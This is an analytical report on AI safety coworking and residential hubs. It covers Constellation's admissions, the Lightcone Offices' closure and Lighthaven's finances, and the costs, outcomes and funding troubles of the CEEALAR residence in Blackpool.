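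Public criticism of whom Constellation admits has been less direct. *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs* called Redwood partly "a gatekeeper to central EA institutions". It noted that Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space Open Philanthropy's staff used at Constellation and had one of its co-chief executives on Redwood's board. It raised the concern that these ties would keep Open Philanthropy from judging Redwood impartially. This complaint is mainly about grants, but it bears on admission because researchers admitted to the building could meet a major funder's staff over lunch.

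The authors also reported that about ten people, roughly half of them Constellation members, had felt pressure to conform or defer there. A woman from ARC Evals, a group that had worked from the office, replied that she had never felt the need to defer. A Constellation staff member replied that the organisation cared about being welcoming and comfortable, and asked people to email him feedback. Neither reply addressed how Constellation chose its members. Constellation has since published criteria for its fellowships, but its criteria for ongoing access remain general.

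Habryka describes Lightcone's later venue, Lighthaven, as both "a lot more curated" and "a lot less insular" than the old Lightcone Offices. Only about 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own team, have a permanent place there, compared with roughly 100 before, and he expects that group to grow very slowly. Many more people, including some from neighbouring communities, come for programmes and events. Lightcone can therefore be selective about whom it supports for years while still letting many others talk to them. An independent researcher can have conversations at Lighthaven fairly easily, but a desk is much harder to get than it was at the old offices.

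## Why some spaces closed

Among the hubs described so far, only the Lightcone Offices have closed, and their operator chose to close them. On 26 January 2023, Ben Pace told members on the internal chat that the office would shut after 24 March. Lightcone later published this message and others in which Pace and Oliver Habryka explained the decision. Pace wrote some of his part in a hurry, so the messages read more like thinking aloud than a considered statement, and are probably more candid as a result.

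Members had expected the office to move to the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel that Lightcone had bought. Habryka instead chose what Pace called "a clean break", to let the team reconsider its relationship with EA and with longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a priority today. Lightcone was also winding up its two Lighthouses, where visitors to the office could stay for up to three weeks. One had already closed, and the other was due to close in a few months.

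### Money and demand

When a reader of the published messages asked whether cost had influenced the decision, Pace replied that it hadn't mattered much and that he expected Open Philanthropy would have kept paying. Another reader understood that the organisations in the office had raised money for a new one within a few weeks, from the same pool of funding. If so, there was still funding and demand for an office.

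Neither founder gave a shortage of money as a reason for closing, although FTX's collapse had made money scarcer. By the middle of 2023, Habryka thought there were good arguments that Lightcone owed the exchange's creditors about $1.5 million, and he thought they might ask for as much as $4 million. The founders' doubts began before the collapse. Habryka wrote his longest list of worries in October 2022, a month before FTX failed, and Pace recalled that for about the last six months of the office the team had expected to do something quite different afterwards.

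Pace mentioned that the office kept taking staff time and effort, causing stress and drawing focus from other projects. Staff time was a small part of Lightcone's costs, so the founders must have thought the distraction did far more harm than the lost hours.

### Habryka's argument that the office might do harm

A shared office makes its members' work easier, whatever that work is. Habryka had valued the Lightcone Offices on the assumption that EA, the rationalist community and the alignment field were "roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems". If that is right, free desks and lunches help solve those problems sooner, and the operator hardly needs to be selective about members. But the office also adds to any harm those communities do.

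Habryka had come to doubt the assumption, and FTX was his most obvious reason. He thought its fraud was unusually large but had causes common in the wider movement, which he saw as careless about honesty and too ready to justify aggressive plans by their intended benefits. His other main reason was that he believed people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had hastened the technology they feared. He also suspected that safety researchers had made AI easier to sell through their work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people rate highly. In his view this had drawn a great deal of investment into AI and might have set off an arms race between Microsoft and Google.

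These worries were about the movement in general, but they applied to the office because Habryka thought Lightcone was helping everything around it grow "pretty indiscriminately". Lightcone could not be sure its desks would go mainly to people who were doing good.

Habryka concluded that the chance of harm was too high to justify so much money and effort, not that the office was harmful. This can be true even if harm is the less likely outcome. If the community had a 70 per cent chance of doing one unit of good and a 30 per cent chance of doing two and a half units of harm, its expected effect would be slightly negative (0.7 minus 0.75), and so would the expected effect of helping it. He added that in many possible futures, perhaps most, he would invest in the community again.

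The evidence supports Habryka's doubt about the movement better than it supports closing the offices. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and FTX all existed before the offices opened in August 2021, so they are evidence of what the movement's ideas and networks had already done, not of how much a shared office adds. Habryka was also unsure how much the movement had affected AI. When a reader asked whether it had brought advanced AI forward by more than a decade, he put the probability at about 3 per cent.

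Habryka doubted his own motives too. He suspected that some of his gloom came from watching his social circle become more professional and lose things he had liked about it, and he noted that people in that position often invent fancy reasons for preferring the old ways. He also felt threatened by the machine learning skills that the field increasingly expected. Admitting these motives makes him a more trustworthy witness, but the motives themselves are a reason to discount his argument a little.

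### Pace's reasons

Pace agreed with the decision, but for a different reason. He believed the team could do something better with its time. For most of the office's life, including much of its last six months, he had thought the people in it were worth supporting. His complaints would probably have led Lightcone to change the kind of space it ran even if Habryka had still had confidence in the movement.

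One complaint was that running two sites meant a lot of travelling. Pace thought he had to spend at least a fifth of his week in an office, and ideally about half, to notice problems and follow changes in its culture. But this was a reason to leave the rented floors, not to close the office, since moving it to the inn would have solved the problem just as well.

Pace's complaint about the office format applies to any building. He had little room to experiment with ways to get members to argue more rigorously or start more projects, because an office commits its operator to leaving members alone. A bad workshop ends in a few days, but people arrange their working lives around an office. Lightcone had also made these commitments to people it barely knew. Pace would have preferred something like a permanent festival of workshops, retreats and events for different audiences, "with perhaps a small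 office for independent alignment researchers".

He was also disappointed that members did little to help one another develop and started few new projects together. He didn't fully know why, but suspected that an office is too small a part of people's lives.

Pace also thought the movement had become more careerist, with many newcomers who mainly wanted an interesting, well-paid job among nice, clever people. He remembered one who was looking for "The next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", two of the best-known figures in alignment research. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, they admitted they knew little about him and were repeating something a colleague often said. This one story doesn't show how common such people were. Any field that starts to pay well will attract people who want the money, and some of them will do good research.

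Finally, he objected that the movement's resources were benefiting projects that did not seem to be built on integrity, truth-seeking or reducing existential risk. His examples included FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the EA movement. Groups he respected more, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had closed or lost support. He feared that most of what Lightcone put into the movement would go to the kind of project he distrusted.

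### What readers objected to

Several readers found it hard to see how office space could lead to such harms. One pointed out that some of Habryka's worries, such as the danger of training models directly on the internet, seemed unconnected to an office. The same reader had the impression that people in the offices thought hastening AI was bad. Pace replied with a story about how an office could contribute to another FTX. In it, a competent, charismatic person with terrible ethics gets a desk because the movement thinks well of them. They recruit able colleagues who expect to do good, then use those colleagues for something corrupt.

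The reader doubted this, arguing that Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, owed his reputation to his money. Pace disagreed. Bankman-Fried had spent years in the movement, held the ethical views its members admired and persuaded respected people to work with him. Pace expected that Lightcone would have invited him in if he had asked, had the offices existed five years earlier, when he was starting his trading firm, Alameda. A hub could plausibly help a fraudster recruit in this way. But Bankman-Fried recruited without one, so a desk would have added little, and better selection of members could have reduced the danger without closing the office.

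In another exchange, a reader asked why so many alignment researchers reported thinking better away from Berkeley. Someone replied that the Bay Area has a strong but ambiguous status hierarchy, in which people feel they must adopt certain views to be taken seriously, and that scarcer funding after FTX collapsed had raised the stakes. A hub could plausibly make this worse by having researchers share a workplace with the people whose approval they need. This mechanism is more modest than Pace's, but it probably affects many more people.

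Another reader thought the movement's mistakes were no argument against the office, since Lightcone could choose whom to admit. Pace answered that the office was meant to serve the EA community, and Lightcone did not get to decide alone who belonged to it. He had avoided the parts of the movement he considered worst, but he had also made a point of welcoming people from poorly connected places, such as the first EA from a particular country, even when he wasn't excited about them. Stricter admission would therefore have meant taking desks away from members who had met Lightcone's own terms. Lightcone later chose people on its own judgement at Lighthaven, which suggests that closing the office was partly a way to start again without evicting anyone in particular.

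One reader argued that the money could have done more elsewhere. The reader assumed that the office had 30 full-time users who would each be a third less productive without it, so it added 10 months of work every month. The reader thought the same money could house and pay 50 people in Europe who would otherwise not be doing safety research. That estimate used the mistaken monthly cost of $185,000. The correct figure would support about 31 people, who would still do three times as much work as the office added on these assumptions. Pace replied that free money mostly attracts people who will go through the motions of pleasing the funder, and that getting them to do difficult, specific work is much harder. He thought free offices were worthwhile only where good teams and good incentives already existed. This is a fair answer to the proposal, but it also means that an office's value depends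 on the health of the movement around it, as Habryka had said.

A philosopher who had been at Oxford when EA was getting started, and who admitted to being biased, argued that the founders' loyalties were inconsistent. If concern about AI had mainly sped up AI development, then MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute deserved a large share of the blame, because they had done much to spread that concern. Yet Pace regretted their decline. Pace could reply that he was judging them by their honesty and not by their results, but he had listed reducing existential risk as one of his values.

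### Where the members went

FAR AI moved directly to its own space, FAR.Labs, which has lasted. The job advertisement *Co-working Space Manager* mentions events there for up to 75 people. It is less clear where AI Impacts and Encultured went. The reader who heard about the fundraising mentioned organisations in the plural without naming them, which suggests that at least one of the two may have joined FAR AI. The closure disrupted MATS less than it might have, because Pace had checked with members that the closing date would not interrupt its mentorships.

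Independent researchers probably had the hardest time. An organisation could raise money for a replacement office, but someone working alone had to find an operator willing to take them. FAR.Labs took months to invite outsiders to apply, and LISA had not opened yet. Independent researchers who knew no one at FAR.Labs or Constellation may have waited months for another desk among colleagues, or paid for one in an ordinary coworking space.

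Because the office was quickly replaced, closing it also did less to prevent harm. One reader asked what difference Lightcone intended to make, since the same organisations would continue similar work with similar funding. If Habryka was right to be worried, most of what worried him continued in another building. The closure ended Lightcone's own part in it and freed its staff, which are reasonable aims but more modest than stopping a harmful movement from growing.

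### Lighthaven and the charge of inconsistency

Lightcone's break from providing office space was short. In the comments on its June 2023 funding appeal, a team member said that a few groups working on existential risk had been using offices at the Rose Garden Inn every day for two months, so they must have moved in within weeks of the closure. Habryka said at the time that he still considered in-person work essential, especially for mentoring. He wanted to build a more distinct culture at the inn that bad actors would find harder to exploit, and to choose a few of the people passing through to work there long term. By September the inn had become Lighthaven, which Lightcone offered for roughly $100 to $250 per person per day.

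In early 2025 a reader asked Lightcone whether its founders had decided that the movement was fine after all, since Lighthaven looked like a more lavish version of an office they had thought might be harmful. Habryka answered that Lighthaven charges for most things, which makes people's dealings with Lightcone "a lot less weird and sycophantic". It also mainly hosts programmes, and gives permanent places to far fewer people than the old offices did. He felt good about supporting everyone in that small group, but would feel "very conflicted" about offering the same to everyone who had used the offices. The team also replied that it had come to regret the movement its first space served, but had never decided that physical spaces were unimportant.

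This is a good answer to the complaint about indiscriminate support, because a venue that subsidises a dozen or so chosen people and charges everyone else has far more control over whom it helps. Lighthaven's format is also close to the festival that Pace described in January 2023, so in that respect Lightcone did what it had said it wanted to do.

Charging is a weaker answer to the worry about harm, because it selects customers who can pay, whether their work is good or bad. A critic who urged people not to donate to Lightcone objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among the speakers. The critic reported that some friends regretted donating after learning about Lightcone's policy, because they had thought they were supporting a venue for reducing existential risk. In 2023 Habryka had named the movement's part in founding OpenAI as a reason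 for doubt. Renting out a hall contributes much less to OpenAI than helping to found it did, and the fee helps to support other work, but the event shows that paying customers are not limited to people Lightcone would choose to support.

Lightcone's view of its own influence has also changed. In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure again argued that LessWrong was important because its ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. In 2023 that kind of influence was one reason Habryka feared he had made the world worse. He now believes the most useful thing he can do is help more people, including those in government, realise how much AI will matter, and probably soon. In October 2022 he thought that talking about alignment mainly got people excited about building AI. The two views could be compatible if officials react differently from engineers.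 He acknowledges that the effects are hard to judge, and says the consequences of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario for which Lightcone built the website, were probably good but "it's certainly not obvious".

### Lighthaven's finances

The Lightcone Offices closed even though funding was apparently available, but Lighthaven has nearly closed for lack of money. Lightcone bought the inn that became Lighthaven in early November 2022, about a week before FTX went bankrupt. It borrowed $20 million from a company owned by Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, to cover the $16.5 million price and $3.5 million of renovation. The property secures the loan, which costs $1 million a year in interest.

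Habryka estimated in 2023 that the site would cost about $1.15 million a year, which he said was roughly the cost of two floors of WeWork. But he assumed that the property would gain 5 per cent in value every year. If it gained nothing, his other figures would give an annual cost of about $2.1 million. A reader who had recently looked for offices in Berkeley said that WeWork was an expensive comparison, since ordinary leases for a similar floor area were listed at $780,000 to $900,000 a year. Habryka accepted the point but noted that his estimate included utilities and servicing.

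According to Lightcone Infrastructure, Lighthaven took in about $3.2 million in 2025 and spent $3.6 million, including interest. Without debt on the property, it would have made about $600,000. Donations covered the $400,000 shortfall and the $1 million in 2024 interest that Lightcone had deferred. Together these took up about $1.4 million of the $3.1 million in donations that Lightcone used that year.

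Lightcone had by then lost most of its large funders. Good Ventures had decided to stop funding this area, which ended the Open Philanthropy support that Pace took for granted in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still supports Lightcone, but Tallinn, whose money the fund helps to direct, gives only half of what it recommends. He had contributed to a $1.7 million payment that settled the claim by FTX's creditors, and he is withholding the other half until he has recovered $1.29 million. Lightcone now depends on Tallinn as both its lender and its main large donor, although the team had wanted more distance from its old funders' movement.

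Habryka warned in December 2025 that if Lightcone Infrastructure raised less than $1.4 million, or failed to secure commitments for more, he expected it to shut down and begin selling Lighthaven. By June 2026 the page for *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million, about $57,000 above Habryka's threshold, although Lightcone may have received other money elsewhere. By March Lightcone was advertising for a campus manager, a designer and a generalist, its first attempt to grow in almost two years, so it does not seem to have been preparing to close.

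Whether Lighthaven can now support itself depends partly on getting an exemption from property tax, worth about $250,000 a year. It projected about $3.5 million in revenue for 2026, $300,000 more than in 2025. Even if all of that increase were profit, it would not close the $400,000 gap. With the exemption, the gap would shrink to $150,000, and only half of the increase would have to be profit to close it. In June its bookings for the autumn were still sparse.

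### Other hubs under threat

Among hubs that have been at risk of closing, the Lightcone Offices seem to be the only case in which the operators had the money and members to continue but decided not to. CEEALAR nearly closed because it ran out of money, and Mox had only a few months' runway in early 2026. The operators of both wanted to continue and had to persuade donors, as did Lighthaven's in 2025.

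Constellation, the other hub that Habryka blamed for worsening the movement's inner circles, stayed open. Redwood handed it over to an independent organisation, and it has kept hiring. In 2025 *Open Thread 406*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed vacancies there for a research programme manager, a "talent mobilization lead", an operations coordinator and IT staff. Constellation also had more room to change than Lightcone, because most people now enter through fellowships and residencies with an end date. If it regrets admitting someone, it can wait for their term to finish, whereas Lightcone had given about 100 people open-ended access.

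Most closures are probably less well documented than Lightcone's. Its founders run a discussion site and are used to explaining their decisions in public, while the operator of a small office can let a lease lapse and tell only the members. The known cases may therefore make closures seem rarer and more principled than they are.

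## The Blackpool residence CEEALAR

CEEALAR, the oldest of these hubs, has come close to running out of money at least three times since 2018. Its staff had to keep appealing to donors, so they published a good deal about what residents did and how much it cost to host them.

Greg Colbourn, who had made money from cryptocurrency, bought the 17-bedroom Athena Hotel in Blackpool for £130,000 in 2018. In *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years* (2018), he invited people to live there free for up to two years while they studied, did research or started projects in the spirit of effective altruism. He promised to pay for the first year himself. The EA Hotel was still applying for charitable status in late 2019 and later registered as the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR). Colbourn has since given it the adjoining building too. He was its executive director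 until July 2025, when Attila Ujvari took over, and he is still one of its three trustees.

### The founding argument

Colbourn's argument began with cost. He expected a resident to cost £5,700 a year with one person in each of the 16 guest rooms. That covered bills, staff, food at £2.75 a day and a stipend of £30 a week. He left out the cost of the building, which he expected to keep its value. Someone living frugally in London needed about £15,000 a year, so the same money would support a person for about 2.6 times as long in Blackpool.

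Residents would also save the one or two hours a day that other people spend on shopping, cooking and cleaning. Colbourn concluded that donors should prefer the Londoner only if that person was about four times as productive as the average resident. This overstates the hotel's advantage a little, because adding two hours to an eight-hour day raises the ratio only from 2.6 to about 3.3. The company of other residents would have to account for the rest.

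The other half of the argument was that one major success would justify the whole project. Funders call this hits-based giving, which means paying for many long shots in the hope that a few succeed well enough to justify the total spending. Suppose a major success is worth £1 million. At £5,700 a year per resident, the hotel would break even if one resident-year in 175 produced one. It's very hard to check whether the hotel meets this seemingly easy target. If it had 20 residents and were exactly breaking even, it would expect one success about every nine years and have a 40 per cent chance of having none after eight. Donors therefore had to judge the argument mostly on smaller results.

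Colbourn also estimated that he might lose roughly £50,000 if the project failed, made up of £20,000 on reselling the building and up to £33,000 on six months of running costs. He thought the project worth trying even with a 50 per cent chance of failure, partly because others could learn from it.

### What a place costs

CEEALAR's own figures for the cost of a resident have risen, and they depend heavily on how full the building is.

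| Period | Basis | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Colbourn's plan, with 16 guests | £5,700 |
| 2018 to late 2019 | Total spending divided by days of residence | £5,300 |
| Year to October 2023 | Costs in the accounts, if there were 20 residents | £9,800 |
| November 2023 | Staff estimate, with 20 residents | £7,500 |
| Current website | Upper limit of £1,100 a month | £13,200 |

The second row comes from *EA Hotel Fundraiser 7*, an appeal from late 2019, when the hotel had spent about £110,400 on 7,600 person-days. The two figures for 2023 don't agree. In *How The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research would use additional funding*, staff told donors that the residence cost £12,500 a month to run. But the accounts in CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2022/23* (2023) show costs of about £196,000 for the year, or £16,300 a month. This included £22,000 for repairs, and CEEALAR finished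 renovating the second building that spring. Even without repairs, costs were £14,500 a month. The staff may have cut spending by November or counted only regular costs.

Even the highest figure for CEEALAR, about $17,000 a year per resident, is below the higher estimate of what the Lightcone Offices spent on each member, and it covers a room and cleaning as well as meals and a workspace. A room in Berkeley at, say, $1,500 a month would cost $18,000 a year, not including food. LISA's budget for one research fellow would support about six people in Blackpool, and one month of the Astra Fellowship's stipend would support one person there for nearly six months.

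### Getting in and living there

According to CEEALAR, applicants pledge to work towards doing the most good they can while they stay. The community manager or any trustee can approve a stay of up to 30 days. For longer stays, one of them interviews promising applicants by video and reports to a committee of trustees, advisers and the community manager. The committee scores each applicant against GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. If there is space, applicants need to seem likely to do at least as much good as donating the cost of their stay to GiveDirectly would. The standard rises as the rooms fill. A majority decides, but any trustee can veto an application.

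Hosting the programmer from Manchester who wants to study interpretability for six months would cost at most £6,600, so the committee would have to believe that her studies would do as much good as a £6,600 gift to GiveDirectly. She wouldn't need the track record or referee that most office hubs ask for. But nobody knows how to compare six months of study with cash for poor families, and the score probably depends a great deal on how likely the committee thinks AI is to cause a catastrophe.

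Colbourn wanted to spare residents detailed grant applications. He thought this would be fair only while demand was low, and he expected the Blackpool location to keep it low. Residents are not formally required to produce more than they cost. He considered asking for one-page reports every three months, but was reluctant to supervise people closely because he had procrastinated through most of his doctorate, and the things he read instead had led to a 3D printing business.

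Usually 15 to 20 people live there at once. Staff provide vegan meals and cleaning, and residents work at desks in their rooms or in the common areas. CEEALAR has since turned the attics into private studies and bought standing desks. The building is two minutes' walk from a beach that is mostly empty outside the holiday season. Colbourn expected the residence to be closer to a "monastery" than a "party house", and warned that old subsidence had left the stairs leaning by about five degrees.

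CEEALAR has shifted its focus towards global catastrophic risks and, more recently, AI safety. The hotel opened to people working on any of effective altruism's causes, including animal welfare and global health, and by late 2019 people working on AI safety or other existential risks accounted for about 45 per cent of the days spent there. In *Celebrating 2023*, staff reported that more than 95 per cent of recent applicants worked on global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI but also pandemics and food shortages. Staff rewrote CEEALAR's theory of change around those risks that year, and in the last months of 2024 they aimed their recruitment at AI safety. Applicants seem to have led the change, though it also suited the donors, since an AI safety fund gave CEEALAR an emergency grant in 2024. In the year to October 2024, the residence still helped to start non-profits concerned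 with sustainable development and animal welfare.

### What residents produced

The staff's most detailed list of results is in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 4* (2019), published that March. By then the hotel had spent about £66,500 on 4,000 person-days of residence, and residents had contributed £7,600 of that. Residents had written 29 posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, completed 12 online courses and produced one of their own. The staff also counted two internships, one job and the "incubation" of three organisations. They warned against dividing the results by the cost, because sending an effective altruist to prison, which is free, would look better on that measure. They thought results per person per day were a fairer measure. Residents had written one post for every 138 days of residence, but many were studying and had nothing to publish.

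The list is more useful where residents estimated what they would have done without the hotel. Chris Leong, who was studying decision theory and infinite ethics, gave each of his six posts a 50 to 90 per cent chance of being written anyway. These probabilities add up to just under four, so by his estimates the hotel was responsible for about two of the posts. Magnus Vinding estimated a 99 per cent chance that he would have written his long critique of prioritising AI without the hotel. A reader added that Saulius Šimčikas, whose post on animal welfare commitments had won a prize, wrote his two posts while employed by Rethink Charity, so the hotel was not the only organisation supporting that work.

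RAISE, a charity on the list that was making an online course about AI safety, grew from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time workers to 4.3 after moving into the hotel. The hotel kept it going when its funding ran out in November 2018, but by late 2019 RAISE had closed, after consulting the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. The staff still counted the extra eight months as a gain, because the team had learned that its plan didn't work. That reasoning is reasonable for any single project, but it makes it hard to name a result that would have counted against the hotel.

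The hotel's best-known figure, an average 2.2-fold increase in productivity, comes from a 2019 survey of residents. Of 19 residents, 15 said they would have been doing the same work elsewhere, mostly more slowly because they would have needed paid jobs. The figure depends on residents' guesses about what they would have done without the hotel, which they gave to the people housing them. With so few residents, one person can also skew the average. One of the hotel's case studies, Markus, had previously managed about two weeks of such work a year. If a single resident went from two weeks to fifty and the other 18 gained nothing, the average would still be about 2.3.

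According to the case studies, the hotel helped residents in different ways. Linda Linsefors had lost motivation doing AI safety research alone in Sweden after an internship at MIRI, and estimated that without the hotel she would have continued at about 30 per cent of her later rate. She found collaborators for two posts and organised three AI safety events, which she says would not have happened otherwise. Max Carpendale, who studied whether invertebrates can suffer, did not think he was more productive there, but gave a 75 per cent chance that he would not have got his job at Animal Ethics without the hotel. Derek Foster would have done similar work, perhaps to a lower standard, and wasn't sure how he would have paid his rent. Chris Leong heard from another resident about a part-time job that left him enough time for research.

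The later evidence is weaker. CEEALAR hosted 60 people in 2023, and in a survey of former residents that year, 80 per cent of respondents were working in effective altruism, most of them on AI safety. Staff did not report how many people responded, or report asking what they would have been doing otherwise. People who have left the movement are also less likely to answer. CEEALAR's own target is for half its residents to go on to careers focused on the public benefit. Among the individual results for 2023, Bryce, a former film-maker, got funding to manage a group called Alignment Ecosystem Development, Nia and George started the British branch of ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, and several residents entered MATS.

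CEEALAR's *Our Alumni* collects statements from former residents, nearly all positive, as one would expect on a charity's own website. Alexandra, who stayed for a month, estimated that she gained at least eight productive hours a week. At £1,100 a month, that is about £30 per extra hour. A resident who would otherwise have had a full-time job gains around 160 hours a month, at about £7 each. The hotel is therefore much better value for people who couldn't otherwise afford to do the work than for those who could.

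Morgan, who works on the resilience of the world's food supply, won a "pretty big grant" while staying at CEEALAR. He says he knew about it only because he was there and everybody was applying, and he thought he was usually too disconnected from the movement to have heard of it otherwise. Living among other applicants probably helps residents hear of grants that a remote researcher could easily miss. But the funder might have given the same money to someone else, in which case the gain to the world is the difference in value between Morgan's project and the next one on the list, which may be much smaller than the grant.

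Onicah knew nothing about effective altruism when she arrived. By the time she left, she had reached the late stages of the application process for a selective charity incubator that had rejected her before. She also credits her six months there with a YouTube channel, most of a book and a coaching business. A donor interested in AI safety would value these results less than she does.

### The doubts of donors and critics

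Objections began in the comments under Colbourn's announcement. A reader named Vollmer expected that anyone with a really promising project would find funding and would do better near experienced people in Oxford, London or the Bay Area. He therefore expected the hotel to attract people whom other donors had turned down. He would rather create $100,000 worth of good for $25,000 than $50,000 worth for $4,000.

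Vollmer's preference makes sense only if good people are scarcer than money, because a donor with $100,000 could support four projects of the first kind, worth $400,000 in total, or 25 of the second, worth $1.25 million. He believed that good people were scarcer in 2018. The hotel's first long-term resident replied that one grant programme had just funded 33 of 722 applications, and doubted that anyone could reliably pick the best 33.

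The hotel's residents in January 2019 were a more mixed group than Vollmer had feared. According to *EA Hotel Fundraiser 2*, seven of the 19 residents who supplied information had jobs at effective altruist organisations and contributed to their costs. Three more had previously had such jobs or grants, five had applied for them without success so far, and four had never applied. Employers or grantmakers had therefore already selected ten of the 19, though the seven with jobs had the least need for charitable housing.

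In March 2019 a supporter offered $100 for the best argument against donating, and compared hiring one researcher for £60,000 with funding ten residents at £6,000 each. Funding the ten is better if each has more than a 10 per cent chance of being as good as the hired researcher. The winning reply came from a donor who had invested in start-ups. He expected the best 5 per cent of projects to be worth more than ten times the average, so he preferred one carefully chosen researcher to ten chosen at random.

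The threshold of 10 per cent also leaves out what would have happened anyway. If residents do 2.2 times as much work at the hotel as elsewhere, about 45 per cent of it would have happened without the hotel, and the threshold rises to 18 per cent. But an organisation that hires a resident would otherwise have hired its second choice. If the second choice would have done 80 per cent as well, the threshold falls to under 4 per cent. The hotel's own model, in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 3*, includes a counterfactual for both the resident and the hire. Nobody had measured either, and the result depends mostly on them.

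Vollmer's worry about isolation from experienced researchers has held up better. Colbourn agreed that the manager and trustees should be experienced, and in late 2019 the hotel was still trying to raise £15,000 to recruit a community and projects manager. Residents mostly describe getting suggestions, encouragement and feedback on a course from one another. They tended to meet more senior people elsewhere, at conferences in London or at MATS. CEEALAR may therefore work best for people who still need time to learn enough to get into a programme with mentors.

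Vollmer also feared that inexperienced people would start harmful projects, such as a clumsy first protest for AI regulation that discredits later efforts. Another reader suggested banning public relations and political work from the hotel. The hotel's first resident answered that someone living among peers has more people around to notice a danger than someone working alone, which is true as long as the peers are willing to object.

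The hardest dispute was over how to value the results. When a reader asked how long each person on the 2019 list had stayed, since some seemed to have produced little, a member of staff declined to say, on the grounds that publishing this would push residents towards work that looks good to outsiders, and the hotel existed partly to protect work that doesn't. This concern has some merit, but it asks donors for a lot of trust. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected the hotel's application in its April 2019 round. One of the fund's members later said that write-ups by various people had persuaded them and they had "broadly come around" to the hotel, so at least one funder needed the kind of evidence that the staff were wary of collecting.

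### Running short of money

In late 2019 the staff hoped that pledges from successful former residents would make the hotel sustainable within three to five years. In 2023 former residents and guests provided about 7.4 per cent of its funding. The rest came mainly from a few large grants, and losing one could threaten the residence.

That happened in the autumn of 2023, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CEEALAR's largest donor, turned it down. In *CEEALAR is funding constrained*, staff told supporters they had less than four months of runway. The accounts for that October show £68,800 in cash, about four months of spending at the year's average. They also show £89,600 owed on a directors' loan account, presumably a loan from Colbourn, although the trustees' report states that the charity had no debts. If its founder had asked for repayment then, CEEALAR's cash would not have covered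 it.

Individual donors, many of them former residents, gave enough for several more months. When CEEALAR had little more than a month of funding left, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities made an emergency grant that covered the rest of 2024, and the EA Infrastructure Fund then paid for another year. By August 2024 CEEALAR had about a year and a half of runway. The Charity Commission's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* lists its income for the year to October 2024 as £284,498 and its spending as £165,577, a surplus that would cover nearly nine months at that rate of spending.

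The shortage of money was also part of the reason that occupancy averaged only 56 per cent that year against a target of 80, according to CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024). Wages and heating cost much the same whether or not the rooms are full, so each resident cost more. If all costs were fixed, reaching 80 per cent would cut the cost per resident by 30 per cent. The real saving would be smaller because food costs rise with occupancy, but filling rooms is still probably the cheapest improvement available to CEEALAR.

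The trustees wrote in August 2025 that another large grant had covered operating costs until about mid-2026. CEEALAR had extended its funding by only about six months since the previous August, and it would need new money in 2026 to stay open. After the 2023 crisis, someone involved with the residence for several years commented that fundraising had taken up much of the staff's and trustees' time and made long-term planning very hard.

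## Mentoring and collaboration as the operators report them

CEEALAR's residents mostly advised one another and met senior researchers elsewhere. Constellation, FAR.Labs and LISA put newcomers and experienced researchers in the same building, and their staff arrange meals, talks, introductions and training programmes to get them talking. Lightcone mostly left its members to themselves.

### From a shared lunch to a joint project

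When recruiting visiting fellows in May 2025, Constellation described how collaboration should work. Someone mentions over lunch what they are working on, someone else has an idea or offers to help, and "before long, they're working on something together". Constellation called this "not unusual" but gave no example. It also praised being able to stop by a colleague's office and get an immediate opinion.

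For a joint project to start, two people have to be in the building on the same day, sit near each other, and understand enough of each other's work to see a use for it. Both then have to want the shared project more than the ones they already have. In an invented example, a member gets a useful comment at one lunch in ten, and one useful comment in ten leads to joint work. That member would start one joint project every hundred lunches on average, or about every eight months if they come in three days a week. At the same rate, a visitor who stays for three months would probably leave without starting one.

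Most of what hub staff do makes one of these steps more likely to succeed. Constellation serves lunch and dinner every weekday and expects visiting fellows to work from the building at least three days a week on average. Members hear short talks about their neighbours' work. Staff also introduce people who would not otherwise meet, which matters more as a building fills up. In September 2025 Constellation promised applicants access to about 150 "network participants", in a notice reposted by the fellowship-listing website Opportunity Desk (2025). Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* now advertises more than 300 weekly visitors, though the two figures may cover different kinds of people. A fellow who met two new people a day, three days a week, would meet 72 in twelve weeks, about half of 150 but only a quarter of 300.

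In the plans for its Founders Residency, a six-month programme due to begin in January 2027, Constellation also argues that organisations benefit from being close together, as technology companies did in Silicon Valley. Organisations in a cluster share talent, find employees and funders more easily, and pick up knowledge that people gain from experience but rarely write down. The comparison is a better argument for moving to Berkeley than for moving into Constellation, since Silicon Valley's companies mostly had their own offices. Constellation expects most of its founders to move into their own space after six months, so it seems to think much of the benefit lasts after they leave the building.

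### What Constellation arranges

Astra has the most structure. At the start of the programme, Constellation pairs each fellow in the technical stream with a mentor. The mentor's organisation proposes projects, and the fellow and mentor choose one. They then meet every week. The fellow meets separately with a research manager, a Constellation staff member who supports the project but does not direct the science. Research managers also run small group meetings and office hours, where fellows can ask any question.

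The first Astra programme, in early 2024, was looser. Constellation let advisers choose when and how to see their fellows, and expected most advisers to work from the office often. The later timetable suggests that Constellation no longer wanted to rely on advisers being nearby. That timetable also needs many more staff. Constellation had 11 full-time employees when it advertised for a programme manager after the 2024 programmes. Its staff list now has 33 names, eight of them in research programmes.

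Constellation's Visiting Fellowship offers only informal mentoring, not weekly supervision by an assigned adviser. In 2025, Constellation told applicants that the fellowship was "an opportunity to work from Constellation, as opposed to a mentorship program". The ideal visitor already had funding and either had a mentor or could direct their own work. Constellation requires no activities of visiting fellows, though its staff help them meet people in their own area.

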